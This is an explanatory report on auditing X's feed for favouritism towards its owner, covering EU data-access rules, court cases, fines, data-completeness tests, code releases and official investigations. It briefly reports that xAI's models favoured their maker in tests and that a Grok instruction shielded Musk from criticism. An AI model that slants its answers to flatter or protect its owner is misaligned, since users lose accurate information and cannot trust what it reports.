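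Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. A researcher may apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The first gives only an initial opinion, and the second makes the decision. For X and most other large platforms, the deciding coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the rules then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If the deciding coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the method of access and the date.

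The platform can't simply refuse, but it can ask for changes by arguing that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the coordinator considers whether the platform has substantiated its objection, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far safeguards would reduce it.

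| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Both | 40 working days |

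If a platform used every step, the process could take about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays or extensions. A researcher who applied at the start of an election campaign would probably not have the data by polling day.

Mediation gives the platform less power than the timetable suggests. The coordinator can decline to take part, the platform pays the costs, and the coordinator's decision stands if the talks fail. But either side can go to court at any point. The law firm Matheson notes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may need to challenge the reasoned request itself under Irish law if it believes the researcher has no right to any data. If the Irish coordinator refuses an applicant, the applicant has 14 days to ask for a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

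### An application about owner favouritism

Musk's endorsement of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) on 20 December 2024, nine weeks before a German federal election, would make a good test case. A researcher could ask whether X then gave Musk's and the AfD's posts more exposure among German users than they would have had under its published policy. The data request might cover October 2024 to March 2025 and include, for comparison, a fixed list of politicians and commentators who had similar audiences before the endorsement.

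The application has to connect this question to a systemic risk. The obvious choice is harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes", since an owner who secretly increased one party's reach could distort what voters saw. The researcher could add the risk to freedom of expression and information, especially if the study also looked for suppression of critics. X has tried to reject research on how people use the platform by arguing that only its "structural and operational systems characteristics" count, but a study of favouritism in ranking would pass even that test.

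The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request. They include what individual users saw, data about recommendations and moderation, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives two groups of users different versions of a feature. Researchers can also ask for other records, but the platform can object to those requests more easily.

| Record | What it could show | Whether the rules cover it |
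|---|---|---|
| Daily impressions for each account, split by source (For You, Following, search) | Whether extra reach came from the algorithm | Yes, as exposure and recommendation data |
| Predicted engagement and final scores for a sample of posts | Whether posts ranked higher than X's own predictions justified | Probably, as recommendation data |
| Visibility limits on each account, with dates and reasons | Whether X held critics back | Yes, as moderation data |
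| Manual boosts, multipliers and exemptions for named accounts | Whether X singled out an account | Arguably, but the examples don't name them |
| Logs of ranking changes and results of A/B tests | When ranking changed and what effect X had measured | A/B tests, yes; the examples mention change logs only for moderation |
| Staff messages about a change | Who ordered it and why | Doubtful, because the rules are about research data |

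The scores would be the most revealing. With the predictions and weights, a researcher could recalculate each post's score and compare it with the one X used:

unexplained multiplier = final score ÷ (w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …)

Suppose a post by Musk had a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and X gave likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 5. The calculated score would be 0.15. If X's final score was 0.45, the post had a multiplier of 3. Known adjustments, such as the lower score for a second post by the same author, might explain part of a difference between the two scores, so the researcher would calculate multipliers for the comparison accounts too. If those stayed near 1 while Musk's and the AfD's rose to 3 on 20 December, a deliberate boost would be by far the best explanation. The researcher could then use the impressions to measure how much the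 boost changed what people saw.

The multiplier would not reveal favouritism in the predictions. To look for that, the researcher could compare predicted engagement with actual engagement. If X's model predicted that 4% of viewers would like the AfD's posts but only 2% did, while its predictions for other parties were accurate, the model was giving the AfD an unearned advantage. That could be an unintentional training error, so the researcher would also need to know when X last retrained the model and on what data.

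X would probably claim that its weights, scores and ranking logs are trade secrets. The delegated act's preamble says commercial considerations are not a ground for automatic refusal, but may justify stricter conditions. For example, the coordinator could let the researcher analyse the scores on a secure system without copying them. The researcher could offer to receive only the multipliers, but then X would do the most important calculation itself. A reasonable compromise would be to take the multipliers for all the posts and the full inputs for a few hundred chosen at random, enough to check X's arithmetic.

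The privacy objection is easier to meet, because the researcher could answer most of the question with daily totals for each account, which would not reveal any user's viewing history. The totals for politicians are still personal data, so the researcher has to explain how the team will protect that data.

X might also say that it no longer has the logs. The coordinator can ask X to substantiate that, but if the logs are gone, the researcher can't get them. This is a good reason to apply soon after a suspicious event.

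### The first year of vetted access

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. They and a colleague wanted data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reported posts and internal moderation guidelines. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria.

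Some of the problems were easy to avoid. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they could not prove their status because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). The other problems were with independence from commercial interests, security, the need for the data and the period requested, and how the team would publish without exposing personal information. Goanta and Iamnitchi had treated the application like a request for research funding. They now recommend treating it as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

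The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. Four months later, still no application had been approved, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The vetted route had therefore produced no evidence about owner-directed bias in its first ten months.

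Applying for data is difficult partly because researchers have to describe records they have never seen. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Klinger and colleagues found that few contain much useful information. They cite the pornography site XNXX's catalogue as a good, if incomplete, example and Meta's as a bad one. Funding is another obstacle, because applicants must show how they will pay for the research, while funders often want to know that the data will be available before they commit money.

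### Democracy Reporting International against X

Researchers have had more success in court, though only with public data. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, and the Society for Civil Rights, another German group, sued X for data on the coming German election. Euronews (2025) reports that less than 72 hours later a Berlin court ordered X to provide access. DRI eventually lost because the court decided that the group had waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

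DRI tried again before Hungary's 2026 election, and this time it gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. The regional court dismissed the case, saying it had no jurisdiction over X, whose EU base is in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher court overturned that decision and ordered X to give DRI access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain that the court treated a refusal of access as a civil wrong, which let DRI sue where it works. The court also held that researchers can themselves enforce a right to public data. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The three writers work for DRI and the Society for Civil Rights, so they naturally present the ruling as a breakthrough.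 Its reach is still uncertain, because other German courts don't have to follow it. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, adds that the EU's courts have not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The other breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA.

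In January 2026 the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted version of the decision, which shows how X had handled applications. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X had no defined process and approved nobody for the first five months. X later mentioned only three employees who assessed requests, all part-time, and its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. It also steered rejected applicants towards paid access, although the data it offered researchers was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

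X's refusals made it harder to check for favouritism, which suited the company whatever its reasons, but the decision doesn't show that X was hiding any. X sold much the same data to paying customers, and it might have neglected the work after cutting its staff so heavily.

The Commission also decided that X could not use its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data from the site. This may matter more to auditors than the fine, because scraping gives them data that X has not selected.

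X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court but still had to produce a compliance plan. On 16 July, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that X would provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The board of national coordinators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, and the Commission clarified several points before accepting it.

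In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out that X's plan promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them. An auditor could confirm that X has a working application form without discovering that half the posts are missing from the data.

### Britain, the United States and the risks to researchers

Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a scheme for research into online safety, but an expert taskforce found in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Access had worsened after X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK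 Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The United States has no comparable federal law. American researchers can still use the DSA to study a risk in the EU, and what they learn may also apply in the US. For instance, if X used the same ranking system in both places, records from Germany showing a multiplier on Musk's posts would be strong evidence that Americans' feeds had one too.

People who study platforms also face legal threats. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. An American judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Marsh and Seiling recall that Facebook threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) say in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that some platforms' representatives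 alluded to possible legal action in meetings about data access. A university or small charity may drop a project to avoid the cost of defending a lawsuit, even one it would probably win.

In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. They included Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues also report that the House Judiciary Committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers. Researchers can still apply under Article 40, but those who travel to America or depend on American funding have more to lose.

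### Checking the data against an outside record

A platform can hand over an incomplete dataset that looks complete. In September 2021 the New York Times reported that data Facebook had given to misinformation researchers covered only about half of its American users. Facebook had left out people whose activity revealed no political leaning. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had published on its most viewed posts. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

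An omission like this can greatly change a result. Suppose political posts make up 10% of what politically active users see and 2% of what everyone else sees. If the groups are the same size, the true average is 6%, but a dataset that covers only the first group gives 10%. No analysis of that dataset alone would reveal the mistake.

The best check is to record what the platform shows users and then look for the same posts in the official data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, did this with one test account on Instagram before the 2024 American election and one on TikTok around the 2025 German election. The accounts collected more than 4,000 posts. The researchers then searched Meta's and TikTok's research tools for those posts and for the technical details each platform had sent to the browser.

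| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts missing from the research data | 49% excluded by a minimum follower count | 18% to 23% inaccessible within weeks |
| Details per post sent to the browser | 236 | 186 |
| Details available to researchers | 100 | 32 |

The missing details included moderation labels and signs that a platform had lowered a post's ranking, which are among the first things an auditor of owner-directed bias would want. Posts were missing too, and on TikTok, political posts disappeared at roughly twice the overall rate, often because they had broken the rules. If a platform removed critics' posts more readily than allies', its research data would omit the removed posts and make its moderation look fairer than it was.

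The percentages come from only two accounts that focused on politics, so they may not hold for other feeds. Meta and TikTok have also changed what they provide since the researchers ran their searches in early 2025. The method is more useful than the exact figures, and X's auditor could use it to test whether X has kept its promises.

### Looking for known posts

Researchers can also search a dataset for posts they know exist, including their own. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) did this and found that TikTok's tool was missing almost 10,000 advertisements, the videos of at least 1% of creators, and some videos from TikTok's own company accounts. TikTok's error messages did not include a reason. TikTok had little reason to hide its own publicity, so a political motive is unlikely to explain all the gaps.

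The number of known posts determines how small a gap the test can find. If a platform omits a share p of posts at random, the chance that a search for n known posts turns up at least one gap is:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a platform's dataset is missing 1% of posts, searching it for 50 known posts has a 39% chance of revealing at least one missing post, and searching for 300 has a 95% chance. To check for bias, a researcher can search for 300 known posts by the owner's allies and 300 by critics. If the dataset lacked 1% of the allies' posts and 10% of the critics', about three of the first group and 30 of the second would be missing, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

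### Asking what changed during the study

Even complete data can mislead if it was collected while the platform was behaving unusually. Meta worked with about two dozen outside academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 American election. One experiment compared users who were moved to a chronological feed with users who kept Facebook's algorithmic one. But Meta had also made emergency changes to the algorithm because of the election. Pierri and colleagues report that Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the published research had not disclosed these temporary changes, and so made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were.

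Suppose, for example, that unreliable sources supply 5% of posts in a chronological feed, 4% in the usual algorithmic feed and 2% in the algorithmic feed under the emergency changes. An experiment run during the emergency would show the algorithm reducing these sources' share of posts by 60%, compared with 20% in an ordinary month.

Representatives of Meta and the chief editors of *Science*, which had published the experiment, responded to the criticism in the journal. In Meta's defence, it had announced some of the emergency measures in 2020, and the experiment correctly compared the feeds that people were getting at the time. However, the result does not necessarily describe Facebook in ordinary months. The project's independent observer concluded that laws allowing research without a platform's permission were essential.

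An owner who knew about a study could exploit the same weakness by suspending a boost until the study ended. Researchers can guard against this by running test accounts for some weeks before they tell the platform about their plans, then checking whether the feeds change afterwards. They should also ask for a log of ranking changes from before, during and after the study. The delegated act requires platforms to supply the change logs that vetted researchers need to understand the data, although a platform can offer alternative information if disclosing the logs would create a significant vulnerability.

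The log needs checking as well. X publicly cut the weight of replies in August 2026, so a log for that month is incomplete if it omits the change. Even if the log includes it, X could still have left out a change that nobody outside the company knew about, and the researcher would need the test accounts' feeds to find it.

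## Reading code, internal documents and official findings

Test accounts can reveal a change that X left out of its log, but they can't show who ordered it. To find that out, investigators need evidence from inside the company, such as source code, staff messages, formal answers to a regulator, or a first-hand account. This evidence also needs checking, because the company often decides how much of it outsiders see.

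### The label for Musk's posts

On 31 March 2023, about six weeks after its engineers reportedly boosted Musk's posts, Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Readers soon found a file with separate tags for posts by Musk, "power users", Democrats and Republicans. Twitter's engineers said they used the tags only to collect statistics, to see whether a change to the system helped or hurt one group more than another. Musk said the party tags made no sense, and Twitter deleted the tags from the public code the same day.

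The published code fits the engineers' explanation, because the tags fed counters and not scores. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a German media institute, writes in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, a stronger claim than the tag alone supports.

A statistic can still influence a ranking. Suppose engineers test 20 changes, and 10 happen to lower Musk's reach. If they drop those 10 because nobody wants to explain the result to the owner, his reach will grow over time, even though no line of code favours him. An investigator could find this only in the test results and the reasons staff gave for rejecting each change.

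The 2023 release also shows the limits of auditing from published code. Platformer's sources said that Twitter had reduced the February boost but kept some of it, yet readers found no multiplier for Musk in the March code. Twitter may have removed it by then or left it out of the release. Either way, an auditor who relied on the public code would have missed the best-documented boost to an owner's posts. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the release lacked key parameters and model weights, as well as the data.

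Even when a multiplier appears in the code, its effect is hard to infer from its size. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns against assuming that this gave the posts two to four times the reach, because users' reactions to a boosted post feed back into its ranking. The actual gain in reach could have been smaller or larger, and only Twitter could have measured it.

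### X's releases in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days, including the code for advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X released the code on 20 January. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found that the release contained no scoring weights, no trained model and nothing about advertising. X described the code as representative of its internal system except for some "scaling optimizations". Çelebi (2026) reports in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* that researchers called the release "redacted".

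X did not keep to the four-week schedule. By the time it published an update on 15 May, four updates had fallen due. A copy of the repository that includes the May update has only three commits (saved sets of changes), so X published at most two updates after the first release.

In the May notes, X lists code for placing advertisements, a set of content classifiers called Grox, and a small trained version of Phoenix, the model that ranks posts. The small model has two layers and is a file of about 3 GB. A researcher could use it to study how this kind of model works, but finding no favouritism in it would be weak evidence that the far larger model X presumably runs has none.

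The programmer Mehmet Aras read the May code file by file and reports in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that 16 files depend on a module X did not publish, so the part that assembles the feed cannot compile. The instructions that Grox gives its language model are missing too. Aras also found a route that places a chosen post at the top of the feed, above everything the ranker selected. Its name, "push-to-home", suggests that it serves people who tap on a notification. An owner could use this route to promote a post, but outsiders could not tell whether that had happened without records of which posts X sent through it.

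X's 13 August release was much fuller. It included the scoring weights in use, the code that trains and runs Phoenix, and the filters that limit a post's visibility, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). It still left out the live model's learned parameters, the Grox prompts and some of the thresholds.

| Release | Main additions | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the old ranking code | Trained models, data |
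| January 2026 | Outline of the Grok-based system | Scoring weights, trained model, advertising code |
| May 2026 | Small trained model, classifiers, advertising code | Scoring weights, live model, prompts |
| August 2026 | Scoring weights, visibility filters, training code | Live model, prompts, some thresholds |

X's claim in January and May to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" sounds broader than it is. A feature is an input to the model, and in the same sentence X claims only to have removed "most" heuristics, which are rules that staff write by hand. The August code contains several heuristics. One multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Another lifts new posts by small accounts to roughly 15th place in the feed. That boost has a limit of 1,000 followers, so it can't apply to Musk, but it shows that X has working code for moving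 a chosen class of posts to a chosen position. Some of the boost's settings depend on which experimental group a user is in, and the public code doesn't show who is in which group.

The August code also includes a label called FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. A platform might well need such a label after a terrorist attack. To find out whether X also used it against the owner's critics, an investigator would need a list of the posts that received it and the names of the staff who applied it.

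X is testing a tool, Under the Hood, that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach over the past month. The company hopes people can "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). If enough critics and allies of Musk donated these files, researchers could compare how often X labels each group. But the comparison would cover only labels. *Demoted, but not labelled*, Onyx Digital Intelligence's outside reading of the code that handles spam in replies, suggests that X may demote a reply without giving it a label that would appear in the file.

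Sometimes an omission from the code matters more than anything in it. X's January code predicted many kinds of click but not clicks on links to other websites. As PPC Land observed, a post could therefore gain no ranking score from readers who wanted to follow its link, even though X had written no penalty for links. The omission suited X, which earns more when people stay on the site. PPC Land calls this "indirect censorship", which seems too strong for a design that treats every outside website alike. The weights published in August included these clicks, at 0.2, compared with 20 for copying a post's link to share it.

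Few people will read the code themselves. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, the most widely shared summary of the August release covered 370,523 lines and came from X's own Grok bot. Grok is a questionable reviewer because, in Finke and Casper's tests, xAI's models favoured their maker more than other companies' models favoured theirs.

### Preferences that no one wrote down

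Even with all the scoring weights, outsiders can't tell whom the system favours, because the weights only combine the model's predictions. The example below compares two posts with the same predicted likes and replies. The predictions are invented, but the weights are the ones X published in August.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% → 0.0250 | 5% → 0.0250 |
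| Reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.0250 | 0.5% → 0.0250 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% → −0.0117 | 0.02% → −0.0468 |
| Score | | 0.0383 | 0.0032 |

Post B scores 92% lower than post A because the model predicts that one viewer in 5,000 will report it, compared with one in 20,000 for post A. If B's author is a critic of the owner, the higher prediction might be accurate, because the owner's fans report critics more often. It might also be an error, or the result of training data that someone chose in order to target critics. The published code would be the same in all three cases.

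Wiedemann argues that X's preferences have moved from the code into the model, which has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. He concludes that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to build his views into the system. His account plausibly explains how a rightward skew could arise, but it describes engagement ranking, which isn't owner-directed in itself.

An investigator with access to the live model could test for favouritism directly by giving it the same viewer and the same post under different authors' names. Some difference in its predictions would be legitimate, since people react differently to different authors. Comparing predicted with actual engagement, as in the AfD example, would help show how much of the difference is legitimate.

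Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised that independent reviewers would check this, according to TechNews 科技新報's *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Ten days later X had named no reviewers and described no procedure, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026).

Test accounts provide a partial check in the meantime, because some of the published rules lead to firm predictions about what feeds will show. For example, X's filters are supposed to drop posts more than 48 hours old. If one account's older posts kept appearing in For You feeds while everyone else's disappeared after 48 hours, X would be exempting that account from its own rule. Passing the test would prove little, since many different systems drop old posts.

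### Proving which model produced a ranking

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. The company would first publish a commitment to its model, a short string of characters calculated from all the model's learned numbers. The string doesn't reveal the numbers, but the company can't later swap in a different model and pretend that it matches. Each time the company scores a post, it can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that it did the calculation correctly without showing them the secret numbers. The proof covers two statements at once:

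C = commit(W, r)

s = model(W, x)

C is the published commitment, W the model's learned numbers, r a random number that helps hide them, x the data about the user and the post, and s the score. The proof shows that the company knows a W and an r for which both statements are true, so the committed model must have produced the score. Anyone with the proof can check it.

A team led by the computer scientist Daniel Kang has built proofs of this kind for the ranker that Twitter described in 2023. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one for a single run of the model took minutes. At five minutes each, proving the scores of 1,700 candidate posts would take a server about six days, and that would cover one feed for one user. X's newer ranker may well be larger and need more computing.

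Proving only a random sample of feeds would take less computation. Each day X would publish commitments to all the feeds it had served, and a regulator would then choose a few hundred for X to prove. X couldn't know in advance which feeds the regulator would pick, so using a different model for even a small share of users would be risky.

The proofs would have several limits. X could remove a post before scoring, so the proofs would also have to cover the search and the filters. X could feed false data about a post into an unbiased model. It could also rearrange the feed after scoring, though a volunteer's browser extension could catch that by comparing the proved order with the one on the screen. The most important limit is that a proof would show only that X used the model it committed to. That model could still be biased, so investigators would have to test it and find out who had shaped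 it.

Because every new model needs a new commitment, outsiders would also have a dated record of model changes, and X could not edit that record later. If a new commitment appeared two hours after the owner lost a public argument, investigators would know which model to examine. The record would be less useful if X retrained its model every day, because a suspicious change would not stand out.

### What officials can demand

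Regulators can demand a company's records. For the largest platforms, the DSA gives the European Commission several powers, but each has a weakness in a case about owner favouritism.

| Power | What it could reveal | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Ranking logs, test results, staff messages | Officials have to know what to ask for |
| Order to preserve records | Changes made while a case is open | Can't recover what the company has already deleted |
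| Inspection of offices | Records the company didn't offer, and explanations of its algorithms | Key staff and servers may be outside the EU |
| Interview | Who gave an instruction, and why | People can decline |
| Yearly independent audit | Gaps between the system and the company's legal duties | The company chooses and pays the auditor |

A company that gives the Commission false or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover. This makes a formal answer more valuable than a press statement, although a carefully worded answer can be true and still leave out the important part.

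Article 37 governs the yearly audits. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The company has to give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations, or why it won't follow them.

An auditor who found a secret multiplier on the owner's posts should in principle report a breach of Article 27, if they count it as one of the system's "main parameters". An auditor who samples a few ranking decisions could miss a rule that affects a single account. It would help to ask every company for a list of the accounts that get special treatment, with the reason for each. The company could remove confidential details from the published report, so outsiders might see the conclusion without the evidence.

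### The Commission's case on X's recommender

On 17 January 2025, four weeks after Musk endorsed the AfD, the European Commission sent X three demands as part of a case it had opened in December 2023. It asked X to provide, by 15 February, internal documents about the recommender system and any recent changes to it. It ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to technical interfaces so that officials could study moderation and how accounts go viral.

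These are close to the records a researcher would want to test whether X favoured Musk and the AfD. But the preservation order applied only to records from its date onward, so it did not protect those from the weeks around the endorsement on 20 December. For that period, the Commission depended on what X still had and handed over.

In January 2026 the Commission extended the preservation order to the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a new investigation into Grok and widened the older case to cover all the systemic risks from X's recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system. It had not yet published a finding on ranking, and the €120 million fine from December 2025 concerned other duties.

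In this case the Commission has to establish whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks its recommender poses, for instance to elections, not whether the owner directed any bias. X could breach that duty through carelessness, without any order from Musk. It could also, at least in theory, do a thorough risk assessment that left out a boost it was quietly giving one account. A decision against X would therefore be most useful for the documents it quotes. A message from an executive asking for a change would be strong evidence of owner direction, even if the Commission cited it only to show that X had not assessed the change.

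### The French criminal investigation

The French investigation of X began closer to the question of intent. In January 2025 prosecutors received two complaints about X's algorithm. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, who was concerned about a narrowing range of views on X and about Musk's personal interventions. In July the Paris prosecutor's office passed the investigation to the gendarmerie. The suspected offences were tampering with an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as part of an organised group.

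Laws of this kind mainly target hackers. It is unclear whether the owner of a system can commit the offence by changing how it ranks posts, and X could reasonably argue that a company is free to alter its own software. The prosecutors would probably need to show that X had changed the ranking secretly and contrary to what it told its users.

X denied the accusations and called the investigation politically motivated. It said the authorities had asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it had refused. It also objected that one of the experts who would analyse the material was hostile to the platform. An expert's views matter less if other experts can rerun the analysis on the same data, so this objection is a better reason to ask for a second expert than to withhold the data from everyone.

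On 3 February 2026 gendarmes searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Noude (2026) explains in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that the investigation by then also covered much graver suspicions than bias in the feed, including complicity in possessing and distributing images of child sexual abuse, sexual deepfakes, and the denial of crimes against humanity. Any of these could have justified a search, so the search does not show that prosecutors had found any bias.

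Prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither came, and the prosecutor's office said this would not stop the investigation. The office had sent two reports to American authorities in March, one to the stock market regulator about possible market manipulation.

By late August, Johanna Brousse, the vice-prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, had called for Musk's *mise en examen* in a book due out on 2 September. This is the step at which an investigating judge formally places a suspect under investigation. It requires serious or consistent evidence, but it isn't a conviction, and the decision belongs to the judge, not the prosecutor. The book may help X, which had again described the case as political after the search, because prosecutors don't usually argue for such a step in a book. But if the gendarmes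 found a message ordering a change to the ranking, the prosecutors' motives would not affect its value as evidence.

### A finding that answers a different question

Official findings about a feed can concern harms other than favouritism. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA because of how TikTok assessed and reduced the risk of harmful repetition. Someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them, which can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults.

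This would not prove that TikTok manipulates its feed for ByteDance, even if the Commission eventually confirms all of it.

According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission drew on several kinds of evidence for an earlier preliminary finding in February about TikTok's addictive features, such as infinite scroll. It used TikTok's internal data and documents, the company's answers to several requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts. Investigators with similar official access could use the same kinds of evidence to study favouritism.

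It also shows how slow these cases are, and an election will usually be long over before one ends. The Commission opened the TikTok proceedings on 19 February 2024 and took almost 33 months to reach a preliminary view on the rabbit hole effect, which the proceedings had covered from the start. After the February finding, IT-Online reported that TikTok could inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and that a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

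### Weighing leaks and former employees' accounts

Leaks are faster, and they have produced most of what the public knows about owners' decisions. The first thing to establish is what the source could see. Platformer's sources on the February 2023 boost described specific code that engineers had deployed, which was evidence that somebody had made a decision. The former Twitter employees who spoke to Fortune in 2024 were also insiders, but they offered an expert opinion rather than evidence of a decision.

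A detailed account also leads to predictions that outsiders can check. Platformer's report matched a jump in the view counts Graham was collecting separately, which someone inventing a story from outside the company would have struggled to do. No measurement can support a vague claim that "the algorithm is rigged", because the claim doesn't predict any particular result.

Several sources are little better evidence than one if they all heard the story from the same colleague. Reporters rarely reveal enough for readers to judge this, because the details might identify the sources. Documents help, but a leaker chooses which ones to release. An email in which an executive asks for a boost may be genuine, but the leaker may have left out the reply refusing the request. A document can also be out of date, like the TikTok moderation rules that the Guardian reported in 2019.

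Companies often respond to a leak by saying the source has a grudge, as Musk did when he blamed a "disgruntled employee". A grudge is a reason to look for confirmation, but people who are happy at work seldom leak, so dismissing every source with a grievance would rule out most leaks. The company's own account deserves the same scrutiny. When xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a new recruit from OpenAI for the instruction that shielded Musk from criticism, he was also an insider with an interest in the outcome, and xAI published no record of the change, so outsiders could not check his account.

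A leak is often most useful for helping officials decide what to demand. Once a source has named a settings file or a date, a regulator can ask for the relevant file's full history, including who edited it and who approved each edit. That request is much harder for a company to evade than a general question about whether it favours its owner.
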